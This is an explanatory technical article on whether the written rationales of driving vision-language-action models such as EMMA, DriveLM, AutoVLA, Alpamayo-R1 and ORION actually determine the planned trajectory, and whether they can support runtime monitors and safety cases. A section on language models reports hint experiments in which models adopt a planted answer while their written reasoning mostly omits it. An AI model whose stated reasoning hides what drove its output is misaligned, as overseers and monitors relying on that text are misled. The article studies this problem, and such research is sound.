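# Reasoning text in vision-language driving models: whether it determines the car's actions and can support a safety argument

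## Text as an intermediate output of a driving model

A vision-language-action model for driving, or driving VLA, is a neural network that takes in camera images and other data about a car's situation and outputs text and a plan for the car's movement. The text usually comes first, and may describe the scene, give a reason or name a manoeuvre. The plan is a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. Developers commonly present the text as a way to see why the car acts as it does.

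When a driving model outputs a correct sentence and a correct path, the sentence may have determined the path, but the output alone does not establish this, because a network can arrive at the two by separate routes. Spyrosoft, a software company, quotes this output in a blog post about Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA from the chip maker NVIDIA: "Stop at the stop line – the straight traffic light is red." If the positions after the sentence stop the car at the line, readers will be inclined to infer that the car stops because of what the sentence states. That inference leads easily to a claim about safety. The Next Web, in *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud*, wrote that a car able to justify a swerve is "easier to certify, audit, and defend than one that simply acts". NVIDIA, in *LLM Info*, makes the same connection when it calls driving decisions with such text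 "inspectable and auditable for safety validation".

### Inputs, outputs and the appeal of the text

A driving VLA takes as input camera images of the surroundings, the ego history, and text such as a navigation instruction to turn left. The ego history is the car's own recent speed, heading and positions; in Alpamayo 1, according to Spyrosoft, it covers the last 1.6 seconds. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025), the technical description published with the model, lists these input types, and *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same set for a driving VLA built at Waymo, the robotaxi company.

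The model generates a rationale and a trajectory from this input. The rationale is the scene description, reasoning or stated decision that the model writes before or alongside its plan. Papers also call it a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a chain of causation, and it ranges from a single sentence to several rounds of questions and answers about the scene. The trajectory is the planned path, given as a series of future positions. NVIDIA states that Alpamayo 1.5 generates 64 positions, one for every tenth of a second over 6.4 seconds, along with sentences such as "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones". Other software then turns the positions into steering, braking and acceleration.

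The rationale is an intermediate output, produced between sensor data and vehicle control, that a person or another program can read and compare with other information. Older driving systems had many such outputs because engineers split the work into modules. A perception module passed a list of objects to a planning module, so an engineer who saw the car swerve for nothing could check whether the list contained an object that did not exist. Hwang and colleagues grant that this design makes debugging easier. An end-to-end network maps images directly to a path and has no such list, and a written rationale only partly replaces it. In a strictly modular system, the planner receives the object list but no camera images, so its plan has to depend on the list. A driving VLA still has the images and the ego history when it generates the trajectory, so its plan can depend on them directly as well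 as through the text.

Developers value reasoning text as an explanation of the car's behaviour, an aid to performance and a possible basis for safety checks. NVIDIA advertises "human-readable reasoning traces that explain why a vehicle makes specific decisions", and Hwang and colleagues write that asking for a rationale before the trajectory "enhances both the performance and explainability of the model". *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an early model in the family, also raises the prospect of safety cross-checks while the car is driving. A program that performs these checks is called a runtime monitor, and it can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback, such as a controlled stop. A monitor might catch a false statement about a traffic light by comparing the colour given in the rationale with the colour reported by a second detector. Whether it would also catch a dangerous plan depends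 on how the plan relates to the statement.

In its description of the newer Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA says the trajectory expresses what the car could do next and the text "provides insights into why". This is a causal claim, which is stronger than a claim that the two outputs are consistent.

### Grounding, consistency and dependence

People who read a rationale beside a sensible plan tend to confuse three separate properties. Grounding means that the rationale's statements about the scene are true, for example that the light ahead is red when the text says it is. Consistency means that the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre stated in the rationale, so if the text announces a stop, the planned positions come to rest. Dependence means that changing the meaning of the rationale, with all other inputs fixed, changes the trajectory accordingly. For example, if someone replaces a rationale for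 stopping at a red light with "the light is green, keep going" without changing the images, a model with dependence no longer plans to stop.

Grounding, consistency and dependence can each hold while another fails. A model may write "stop for the pedestrian" on an empty road and plan a stop, in which case the text is consistent with the path but ungrounded. It may also report a red light correctly but plan to drive on, so that the text is grounded but inconsistent with the path. Strong dependence is not good in itself, because a model that relies on poorly grounded text will act on the errors in that text.

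Research on driving VLAs also borrows an older distinction from natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the software reached the prediction. They argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. For similar reasons, they object to scoring explanations against human-written reference answers, which pulls the evaluation towards what the model ought to have done. If a panel of driving instructors approved every rationale a car produced,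 that would show only that the rationales are plausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg also advise assessing how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and region of the input, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Because an explanation leaves out some of the process it describes, a determined critic will always find some input on which the two diverge. A driving model's rationale could, for example, reflect its plan well on a motorway and poorly at a construction site.

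### What the notation permits

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, write the process in two steps. Let *x* stand for everything the model receives, that is, the camera images, the ego history and the written input. Let *c* be the rationale and *a* the trajectory. Then

*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*), and then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*).

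The first expression means that the model assigns a probability to each possible text, given the input, and samples one. The second means that it then does the same for trajectories, given both the input and the text it has just written.

The *c* in *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*) looks like proof that the text matters. In fact it records only that the text is available when the model generates the trajectory. Nothing in this form prevents training from producing a network for which

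*p*(*a* | *c*, *x*) = *p*(*a* | *x*) for every *c*,

so that any text at all, including nonsense, leaves the distribution of paths unchanged. Training could equally produce a network for which *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*) = *p*(*a* | *c*), where the path follows from the text alone. Every mixture between these extremes has the same form.

The joint distribution of text *c* and path *a*, given input *x*, can be factored as *p*(*a*, *c* | *x*) = *p*(*c* | *x*) *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*), with the text first, or as *p*(*a*, *c* | *x*) = *p*(*a* | *x*) *p*(*c* | *a*, *x*), with the path first. The order is therefore an engineering choice. Hwang and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to quality once training had converged, and they suggest generating the path first and omitting the text when time is short. A rationale generated after the path cannot have influenced it, but the text and path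 shown on the screen could look the same in either order.

### Three models that stop for the same light

Three hypothetical driving VLAs receive the same input. The car has slowed from 10 to 6 metres per second over the past two seconds, the light ahead is red, and the stop line is 9 metres away. Each model writes "Stop for the red light" and plans a smooth stop at the line, with the car 5 metres past its current position after one second, 8 metres after two and 9 metres after three.

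The text-driven model generates the sentence from the image and computes the stop from the sentence. The image-driven model uses the red light in the image to produce the sentence and the stop separately, so the sentence has no effect on the path. The history-driven model also generates its sentence from the image, but its path only continues the car's recent motion. The car has been slowing by 2 metres per second every second, and at that rate it will stop after three seconds and 9 metres, with or without a traffic light.

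The three models produce identical output records, all grounded and consistent. Testing more scenes will eventually expose the history-driven model, because when a light turns red while the car is travelling at a steady speed, it will write about stopping but plan to drive on. The image-driven model is much harder to tell apart from the text-driven one, because its text and path will agree in every scene as long as both respond correctly to the light. Errors in the log do not settle whether the text determines the path either, since glare that hides the light may make both wrong without either influencing the other.

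Interventions do distinguish the models. In a text intervention, an experimenter replaces the model's rationale with other text and decodes the trajectory again, keeping everything else fixed. Two other experiments change the image or the ego history and let the model write a new rationale. The table gives each model's planned position three seconds ahead. A position of 9 metres means the car stops at the line, and 18 metres means it continues at 6 metres per second.

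| Change | Text-driven | Image-driven | History-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 m | 9 m | 9 m |
| Rationale replaced by "The light is green, keep the current speed" | 18 m | 9 m | 9 m |
| Light in the image changed to green | 18 m | 18 m | 9 m |
| Ego history changed to a steady 6 metres per second, light still red | 9 m | 9 m | 18 m |

Only the text intervention distinguishes the text-driven model from the image-driven one. It measures *p*(*a* | *c*′, *x*) for a text *c*′ that the model would hardly ever write in response to *x*. Even long logs of normal driving contain almost no such pairs. Real networks probably mix the three types, in proportions that may change from scene to scene, so an experiment will usually show how much the action depends on the text rather than place the model in one type.

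### Measuring how far a plan moves

Researchers measure the distance between two trajectories with average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between corresponding positions, and final displacement error (FDE), the distance between the last positions. When the text intervention changes the text-driven model's planned positions from 5, 8 and 9 metres to 6, 12 and 18 metres, the positions differ by 1, 4 and 9 metres. The ADE is about 4.7 metres and the FDE is 9 metres.

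Both measures conventionally compare a plan with the path that an expert driver took. Manalu and colleagues instead use them to compare two plans from the same model, one from before an intervention and one from after. A large value then means that the intervention moved the plan a long way, but it doesn't show which plan is better or safer. Both measures also count a metre further along the lane the same as a metre sideways into oncoming traffic.

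Comparing a plan with a recording is an open-loop test, because the plan has no effect on where the recorded car goes. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car, in a simulator or on the road, and so affects the next camera images. AlpaSim, the simulator that NVIDIA publishes alongside Alpamayo, runs closed-loop tests. In a recording, the human driver has often begun to brake already, and the history-driven model can score well by continuing the braking in its ego history. In closed loop, that history consists of the model's own earlier movements, so it contains no braking to continue unless the model has started to brake.

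### The dispute over written reasoning in language models

Researchers debated whether written reasoning determines a model's output for language models that answer questions in text before they asked the same about cars. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper that first circulated in 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They ask that the conclusion causally depend on the stated steps, that no critical cause be missing and that the reasoning be sound. Much of their evidence comes from experiments that plant a hint in the question. Models often adopt the planted answer, yet in one such experiment the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They think a likely cause is that a network computes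 along many routes at once, while a text can describe only one. In their hypothetical driving example, the vision system registers a cyclist as a static sign, the text reports no obstacles, and engineers look for the wrong fault. They also used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on such reasoning, with additional manual checks in high-stakes fields, and concluded that 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems base methods or safety arguments on the assumption that the text is faithful. This count does not show how often that assumption is false.

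Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a text can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They reproduced the hint result, with at least 80% of cases failing the test in their main experiments, and then ran other tests on the failed cases. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in 60% for one small model with one type of hint. They also separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text, and found that reasoning that never mentions a hint can still transmit part of its influence. They could only partly explain the omissions by a lack of space in the text. Drawing 16 samples instead of one raised the chance of at least one mention to nearly 0.9 for one model when the hint was a professor's opinion, but it hardly helped their smaller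 models when the hint was in metadata or visual markers.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful text need not spell out every computation and that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, though they regard any notable degree of it as dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava state that they are not claiming all written reasoning is faithful. For driving, their arguments imply that a count of omissions is a poor guide to whether the plan depends on the rationale. A rationale that mentions the red light but omits the braking car in front may still determine the plan, and one that mentions both may have no effect on it.

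The definitions of faithfulness can give different answers for the image-driven model. Its sentence mentions the red light, and the red light did cause the stop, so one could defend the sentence as faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. But it doesn't meet Barez and colleagues' requirement that the conclusion depend on the stated reasoning. This stricter requirement seems better for a car, because the image-driven model's text and plan agree only because training happened to make both respond to the same light. In an unusual scene, they could disagree without warning.

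### From explanation to safety case

A car's explanations could make it easier to certify by supporting its safety case. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, describe a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a specific context. For road vehicles, safe means free of unreasonable risk. The context might be motorway driving in dry weather, and an argument that holds there may fail in a city. A developer could submit a log of rationales as evidence, but the log has to support a particular claim. The three models above would produce identical logs at the red light, yet the claim that the car stopped because the light was red is true of only two of them, and the claim that it stopped because of its written decision is true of only one.

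## How the text is learned and how it reaches the trajectory

The architecture of a driving VLA can partly show, without an experiment, whether the written rationale determines the car's actions. If no computation leads from the rationale to the trajectory, the rationale cannot have caused the car to stop, even if the log contains a written decision to stop. If one does, the rationale may have caused the stop, and only a test can show whether it did.

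The language model inside a driving VLA generates its output in small units called tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or special symbols. It computes each token from the input and from all the tokens before it. For EMMA, Hwang and colleagues write the probability of an output *O* = (*o*₁, *o*₂, …) as

*P*(*O* | *T*, *V*) = *P*(*o*₁ | *T*, *V*) × *P*(*o*₂ | *o*₁, *T*, *V*) × *P*(*o*₃ | *o*₁, *o*₂, *T*, *V*) × …,

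where *V* stands for the camera images and *T* for the written input. A token can influence the tokens after it and none of those before it. Whether a rationale can affect a path therefore depends on what the model generates first, and on what the component that produces the path receives as input.

### Paths written as text

*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz et al., 2023) breaks driving down into linked questions and answers about a camera image. Its model, DriveLM-Agent, starts from the general vision-language model BLIP-2 and works through five stages. It locates the key objects (perception), estimates what they may do (prediction), lists safe actions for the car (planning), picks one of 25 categories of behaviour, and generates the trajectory (motion). Each behaviour category combines one of five speed categories with one of five steering categories.

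The questions form a graph, with a link wherever one answer should inform another. For example, a planning question about a sedan may link back to a perception question about a pedestrian. When the model reaches a question, the system copies the linked questions and answers into the prompt after the word "Context:". The behaviour question receives the answers from perception, prediction and planning. Text can influence the path in DriveLM-Agent because generated answers become input to later stages. But the model also receives the scene image, so it can produce a path without relying on the text. DriveLM-Agent trains on all the questions but answers only a selection of them when it drives, which shortens the text.

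EMMA outputs everything as plain text, including the positions of the trajectory, which are written as decimal numbers. Before the trajectory, it generates a four-part rationale. The first part describes the weather, time of day, traffic and road. The second lists the road users that could affect the car, each with coordinates on a map seen from above, such as a pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]. The third describes what those road users are doing and may do next, and the fourth gives one of 12 high-level decisions, such as keeping the current low speed. The decision can influence every number in the trajectory because it comes first, but the images and the ego history are also inputs to each number.

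*OmniDrive* (2024) presents a set of driving questions and answers with two baseline models, one that starts from a vision-language model and one that starts from 3D perception. In *ORION*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe OmniDrive's method as compressing the scene features and then predicting the trajectory as text. But a trajectory in text form does not have to follow an explanation. In a question-answering model, the two may be answers to separate questions. The explanation can influence the trajectory if the earlier exchange stays in the model's context, as in DriveLM-Agent, but not if each question starts from a fresh context. This is true even though the same network produces both answers and a screen could show them side by side.

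### Movements as tokens

Language models handle long strings of coordinates poorly. Fu and colleagues compared several output formats using the same sensors, vision encoder and language model. They tested each format in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The benchmark's driving score combines route completion with penalties for violations. The version that wrote its path as plain text scored 42.23, and the full ORION design scored 77.74.

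*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the numbers with 2,048 special tokens, each representing a small change in the car's position and heading. The set of movements comes from clustering vehicle motion. The model outputs a sequence of these tokens, which a look-up table converts into positions. The movement tokens share a vocabulary with the words, so the rationale and the path form one sequence, and the rationale can influence the path as it can in EMMA. The images, the navigation instruction and the car's current speed, acceleration and past actions remain inputs throughout.

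In slow mode, AutoVLA writes out its reasoning before the movement tokens. In fast mode it writes only a short fixed template, to the effect that the scene needs no reasoning, and then the path. Because the template is the same in every scene, no written reason can have determined the manoeuvre in fast mode. Zhou and colleagues then penalise unnecessary reasoning through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its outputs. A log of AutoVLA's driving would therefore contain explanations mainly for scenes handled in slow mode.

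### Separate trajectory decoders

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* uses two networks. A language model receives the images and the car's past motion and generates a short explanation that links a decision to its causes. It stores internal vectors for each token it processes. A second, smaller network, the action expert, generates the path from these vectors using attention, which computes a weight for every stored token and adds up the vectors in proportion to these weights.

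The action expert does not write tokens. It describes the path as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, and generates them by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a usable output in small steps. During training, NVIDIA mixes the recorded controls *a* with noise *ε*,

*a*ₜ = *t* *a* + (1 − *t*) *ε*, with *t* between 0 and 1,

and trains the network to output the direction from the noise to the recording, *a* − *ε*. Suppose that the recorded acceleration is −2 and the noise is 0.5. Halfway between them the mixture is −0.75, and the correct direction is −2.5. When the car is driving there is no recording, so the network starts from noise and takes ten steps:

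*a*ₜ₊₀.₁ = *a*ₜ + 0.1 × *v*(*a*ₜ, *o*, *Reason*).

Here *v* is the direction the network predicts, *o* stands for the images and ego history, and *Reason* is the text. If the network predicts −2.5 at each step, 0.5 becomes −2 after ten steps.

Since *Reason* is an input to *v*, the text can influence every step. But *v* may also be the same for every text, for instance if the weights on the text tokens are close to zero. Large weights would not prove that *v* depends on what the text says, because the language model had access to the images when it computed the vectors stored for each word. The vectors for "red" may therefore contain the distance to the stop line as well as the colour. An action expert could rely heavily on the vectors at the text positions and still depend very little on what the words mean.

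NVIDIA also trains the language model to predict the recorded path, as 128 special tokens after the explanation. The car instead follows the action expert's path, because the action expert is faster and gives smoother paths. While the action expert trains, NVIDIA blocks its error signal from reaching the language model, so errors in the expert's path do not change how the model writes explanations. A later round of reinforcement learning rewards agreement between the explanation and the path.

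ORION, which researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi built, has a narrower link. A first module compresses the camera images into scene tokens and retrieves history tokens from a memory of earlier frames. The language model uses them to answer questions about the scene, the past and the right action. The last question prompts it to produce a special planning token *s*, which Fu and colleagues write as

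*s* ~ *p*(*s* | *x*ₛ, *x*ₕ, *x*_q, *x*ₐ), and then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *s*),

with *x*ₛ for the scene tokens, *x*ₕ for the history, *x*_q for the question and *x*ₐ for the generated answer. The planner receives only the vector for *s*. It maps that vector to a probability distribution in a compressed space, samples from it and decodes the sample into positions.

The text can affect ORION's path only through the planning token *s*. But the scene and history tokens also feed into *s*, so it can encode the whole plan without using the answer. The training schedule makes this likely. Fu and colleagues first train the model on questions and answers, then on planning without supplementary questions and answers, and finally on both together. So the model learns to produce a planning token without an explanation before the two are combined.

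### What a connection can prove

The table lists the routes in each design. It omits *OmniDrive* because the routes in a model of that kind depend on how the developer poses the questions.

| Model | Text before the path | Route from text to path | Route around the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM-Agent | Answers about objects, their likely motion, safe actions and behaviour | Answers become context for later questions | Scene image |
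| EMMA, rationale first | Scene, critical objects, their behaviour, one of 12 decisions | Earlier tokens in the same sequence | Images, ego history, route command |
| EMMA, path first | None | None | All inputs |
| AutoVLA, slow mode | Step-by-step reasoning | Earlier tokens in the same sequence | Images, vehicle state, instruction |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | Fixed template | None that could transmit a reason | All inputs |
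| Alpamayo-R1 | Short causal explanation | Stored vectors of the text tokens | Stored vectors of images and ego history |
| ORION | Answers about scene, past and action | Planning token | The same planning token |

Only two rows in this table allow a firm conclusion, and neither conclusion requires an experiment. When EMMA generates its path first, or AutoVLA runs in fast mode, the path does not depend on a written reason, as long as the system does not feed the text into the next planning cycle.

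For every other row, the design is equally consistent with the text-driven and the image-driven model from the previous section. EMMA and AutoVLA also show that the conclusion can differ between two settings of the same system, so any claim about dependence on the text must specify the setting in which the car drives.

A design could force the trajectory to depend on the text by giving the path generator nothing else. None of these designs does so, with good reason. A sentence such as "stop for the red light" does not give the distance to the stop line, which a planner needs to stop the car in the right place.

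### Where the training text comes from

Driving VLAs learn from recordings that contain images and paths but no rationales, because drivers do not write down their reasons. Someone has to add the text afterwards, when the car's next move has already been recorded.

Human annotators wrote most of the DriveLM text that accompanies nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Sima and colleagues covered 4,871 frames with about 91 question-answer pairs each, inspected a tenth of every batch and sent back the batches that failed. But a formula computes the behaviour category from the average distance that the recorded car went on to travel forward and sideways.

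Sima and colleagues built their second dataset in the CARLA simulator, where a rule-based program called PDM-Lite drove the car. Software then turned the simulator's data and the rules that PDM-Lite had triggered into about 1.6 million question-answer pairs. The text can state the real cause of an action because PDM-Lite's rules are known. But it explains PDM-Lite's driving, and a network that learns to imitate both the driving and the text may produce them by a different process.

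For EMMA, Waymo automated the whole procedure. Existing perception and prediction models pick out the critical objects, and Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, describes the scene and what the objects are doing. A simple algorithm computes the decision from the path the car then took.

Other developers show a language model the car's action and ask it for the reasons. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, the recorded driving action as a hint and collected about 45,600 explanations for the nuPlan dataset and 7,200 for Waymo's. Fu and colleagues gave a similar model the car's next speed decision and next direction and asked it to explain them. Their dataset has 2.11 million question-answer pairs for training. *OmniDrive* also derives its text from paths, including simulated ones, by asking what would happen if the car took them.

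NVIDIA's researchers criticise this practice in *Alpamayo-R1* because an annotator who sees a whole clip may cite later events that the model could not have observed. Their human annotators therefore start by watching only the two seconds before the decision and listing possible causes. They then watch the next six seconds, name the decision and write an explanation from the causes already on the list. They can choose at most one speed decision and one direction decision, both from a fixed set.

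Language models such as GPT-5 label most of the data by a similar procedure. They look for causes in the past two seconds, determine the decision from the future video and path, and keep only the causes that bear on that decision. An explanation therefore can't cite a pedestrian who had not yet appeared, but the labelling model can still choose whichever of the things visible beforehand best fits the outcome it has seen. NVIDIA reports that its structured explanations scored 132.8% higher for causal relationships than free-form ones. GPT-5 did the scoring, and its verdicts matched those of human evaluators 92% of the time, but the score may be too high because GPT-5 also wrote some of the labels.

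### What text derived from the path teaches a model

Text that someone derived from the recorded path gives the network a reason to use it, but only in some scenes. Let *m* be the decision that an algorithm computes from the recorded path *a*. The information that *m* provides about the path, beyond what the input *x* already provides, is

*I*(*a*; *m* | *x*) = *H*(*m* | *x*) − *H*(*m* | *a*, *x*) = *H*(*m* | *x*).

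*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The term *H*(*m* | *a*, *x*) is zero because the path determines the decision. The remaining term is the uncertainty about the decision given only the images and the ego history.

Suppose that a light turns yellow at a distance where half of the recorded drivers brake and half drive on, so the uncertainty about the driver's action is one bit. A model that imitates these recordings well will write "stop" half the time and "continue" half the time, and it can lower its training error by making the path follow whichever it wrote. If the light has been red for some time and every driver stops, the uncertainty is zero. The word "stop" then adds no information to the images, and the training error is the same whether the path is computed from the word or from the pixels. On this idealised account, the path is most likely to depend on the text in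 ambiguous scenes, and this dependence is least certain in clear ones, so an average over a whole dataset could hide the difference.

The yellow light example also shows that a car's actions can depend on the text without the text giving the true reasons for them. Annotators who know the outcome may describe the same scene as "too close to stop safely" if the car drove on and "enough room to stop" if it braked. A model trained on both sentences could always follow its text, even though it learned those reasons from justifications written after the result was known.

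### The paired-annotation study

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, measured how much knowing the outcome distorts a model's explanations. They took 100 scenes, 70 from Waymo's public data and 30 from an internal collection, in which the car braked hard, came to a stop or turned sharply. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B wrote two rationales for each scene. Both prompts contained the same instructions, 12 camera frames and information about the car's motion, but only one included a block of text with the car's recorded path for the next five seconds. Both asked the model to infer a decision from the scene rather than justify a known one.

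Two annotators scored all 200 rationales independently, without knowing which version had produced them or seeing the recorded path. They gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for grounding, absence of hallucination, specificity and causal coherence. Huang and colleagues counted a rationale as a severe hallucination when an annotator gave it 0 for absence of hallucination, meaning that it invented a consequential object, event, traffic control or interaction. The rate of severe hallucination was 50.0% when the model had the recorded path and 29.0% when it did not. In one case, the model with the path invented a sign that required a turn.

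Each annotator then compared the two rationales for every scene side by side. Across the 200 judgements, annotators preferred the rationale written without the path 121 times and the one written with it 48 times, with 31 ties.

Because the two prompts differed only in the one block, the recorded path very probably caused the gap. The size of the gap may not carry over to other settings, since the scenes were chosen to be difficult, a single model wrote all the text, and there were only two annotators. Actual pipelines also use different prompts. Fu and colleagues ask directly for reasons, which could make the model more likely to invent them, while NVIDIA separates causes from outcome, which could make invention less likely. The comparison did not test whether a car trained on the worse text drives worse.

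The result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' report that giving the model the true action greatly reduced nonsensical explanations, although the two seem to conflict. A model that has the true action will rarely explain a left turn when the car went right, but it sometimes makes its explanation fit the path by adding a sign or a pedestrian that isn't there. The text then becomes more consistent with the path but less grounded in the scene, and a developer who checks it only against the path would miss the loss of grounding.

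Huang and colleagues say they measured causal faithfulness, but their annotators judged it by reading the rationales. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the scores are closer to a careful measure of plausibility and grounding. They don't show which inputs produced the decision in the model that wrote the text. Even when the recorded path was hidden, 29% of the rationales contained a serious fabrication, so such text still needs further checks before it is safe to train on.

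### Showing the path after the decision

Huang and colleagues' remedy is a two-turn training method that keeps the recorded path out of the reasoning and uses it to check the result. In the first turn, a vision-language model receives camera frames, the ego history and a navigation instruction, and writes its reasoning and a decision. In the second, it receives a list of candidate paths and has to select the one that best matches its decision. One candidate closely approximates the recorded path, and the others are similar but wrong.

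The reward for an attempt is a product,

*R* = *R*_choice × *R*_reasoning.

*R*_choice is 1 for the correct candidate and 0 for any other. *R*_reasoning is the share of a weighted checklist that the reasoning satisfies. Another model writes the checklist for each scene in advance, without access to the recorded path, and a judge model that receives only text applies it. An attempt that selects the right path and meets 70% of the checklist scores 0.7, while one that selects the wrong path scores 0, however persuasive its explanation.

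On a test of 500 demanding scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, chose the right path 28.1% of the time when it saw the candidate paths from the start. Showing the candidates only in the second turn raised this to 56.6% without any training, and the full method raised it to 77.9%. Huang and colleagues also trained two versions with a reward only for the correct choice. The version that saw the candidates from the start reached 61.1%, and the one that saw them later reached 76.4%. When a model can compare candidates from the start, it seems to reason about the comparison and neglect the scene.

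These figures measure selection from a list, and no car drove the selected paths. In the second turn, the prompt instructs the model to treat its decision as binding, but the camera frames are still in its context, so it could bypass the text and select a path directly from them. Deferred exposure should produce better reasons, but intervention experiments are still needed to determine whether the path depends on them.

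### Shorter text and closer links since 2025

Newer designs have largely replaced the approach of DriveLM, EMMA and OmniDrive, in which a general language model answers questions or writes coordinates. AutoVLA, ORION and Alpamayo-R1, all from 2025, give the path its own tokens or its own decoder. Reasoning-VLA (2025) produces the entire path in a single step, using learned queries to extract it from the language model's features. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, from the end of 2025, still lists aligning symbolic reasoning with continuous control among the field's unsolved problems.

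Speed is one reason for the change, since every word of a rationale takes time to generate. *RT-VLA* (2026) attributes substantial delays in earlier driving VLAs to large vision-language models and word-by-word reasoning. AutoVLA's fast mode saves time by omitting the text in easy scenes. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) shortens the text in all scenes, replacing sentences with two to six tokens that represent driving intentions and condition a flow-matching path generator.

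Other work tries to tie the trajectory more closely to the reasoning. *AutoVLA-D* (2026) derives a geometric condition for the trajectory from the reasoning and scores 92.0 on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark, higher than earlier driving VLAs reported. Removing the condition worsened results on nuScenes. This shows that the condition helps the path generator, but not that the meaning of the reasoning does, because a learned condition can contain information about the scene that the words leave out. The title of a 2026 survey, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, reflects the same move away from free text.

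Intention tokens like those in *XCoT-VLA* give a monitor little to compare with the scene, because a token that means "stop" gives the manoeuvre but doesn't mention the red light. They are easier than written reasoning to compare with the path, however, and easier to test, because an experimenter can swap one token for another instead of writing a convincing false paragraph.

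## Training with and without the text

Most evidence that rationales are useful comes from ablation studies. In these, a developer trains two models from the same pretrained network on the same recordings, but teaches only one to write a rationale with its trajectory, and then compares their driving scores. Developers have run such studies on many driving VLAs, including Alpamayo-R1 and SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

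If a model trained with text scores higher than one trained without it, learning to write the text was useful, but the text may still have no effect on the path while the car is driving. A network that learns to describe the pedestrians near a crossing has to extract their positions from the images, and this can improve the path even if the path doesn't depend on the words. The comparison also involves two networks with different weights, whereas a text intervention changes the text inside a single network.

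Equal scores are also inconclusive. In the red light example, the text-driven and image-driven models stop at the same point and would score the same, but only the text-driven one would drive on if someone changed its sentence.

There is also a limit to what the text can add while the car is driving. The model samples its rationale *c* from its input *x*, so once *x* is known, *c* has no further information about the path *a*\* that a good driver would take:

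*I*(*a*\*; *c* | *x*) = 0.

The rationale can therefore help only as an intermediate calculation, by putting into words something the network would otherwise fail to work out from its input. If the images do not improve the score on a benchmark, a description of them is unlikely to do so either.

### EMMA's gain, part by part

Hwang and colleagues trained versions of EMMA with different parts of its four-part rationale and compared each with a version that wrote only the path. They used 24 million driving scenarios from Waymo's internal data, and the model predicted the next five seconds from two seconds of history. The scene description alone did not improve planning (0.0%), while the list of critical objects alone improved it by 1.5% and the high-level decision alone by 3.0%. Objects and decision together improved it by 5.7%, more than the sum of their separate gains, and adding the description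 of what the objects were doing raised this to 6.7%.

The scene description most resembles an ordinary explanation, but it did not improve the planned path. Hwang and colleagues still credit it with making the model more explainable, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms is at most a claim about plausibility. The decision was the most useful single part. An algorithm had computed it from the recorded path, so it gave the network a partial answer to the planning problem during training.

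In a separate comparison, the rationale reduced EMMA's five-second error from 0.681 to 0.664 metres, or 2.5%. For EMMA+, a version pretrained on the internal collection, the error fell from 0.610 to 0.543 metres, or 11%. The benefit of the text therefore grew with the amount of driving data.

The model probably did not achieve these gains by using the text to plan the path. Hwang and colleagues found that the order of text and path made no significant difference to quality, and a path generated before the text cannot depend on it. If EMMA drives about equally well with the path first, most of the 6.7% probably comes from what the network learned while training to write rationales. This inference is tentative because they report the finding in a single sentence, without figures. The results also date from 2024 and a model built on Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, so the size of the gain may differ in current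 models.

### Different amounts of context in DriveLM

DriveLM-Agent picks a behaviour category, then generates the car's path from it. Sima and colleagues varied how much text the model receives before it picks the category. One version received no earlier answers, a "chain" version received only the final planning answer, and a "graph" version received all the answers about perception, prediction and planning. As a baseline, they trained the same network to go directly from image to path. They trained every version on nuScenes and also tested it, without further training, on 1,000 frames from Waymo, which uses different cameras.

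| Version | Behaviour accuracy, nuScenes | ADE, nuScenes | Behaviour accuracy, Waymo | ADE, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to path directly | – | 2.63 m | – | 2.78 m |
| Behaviour first, no earlier answers | 61.45% | 1.39 m | 35.70% | 2.76 m |
| Behaviour first, chain | 50.43% | 2.07 m | 34.62% | 2.85 m |
| Behaviour first, graph | 57.49% | 1.74 m | 39.73% | 2.63 m |

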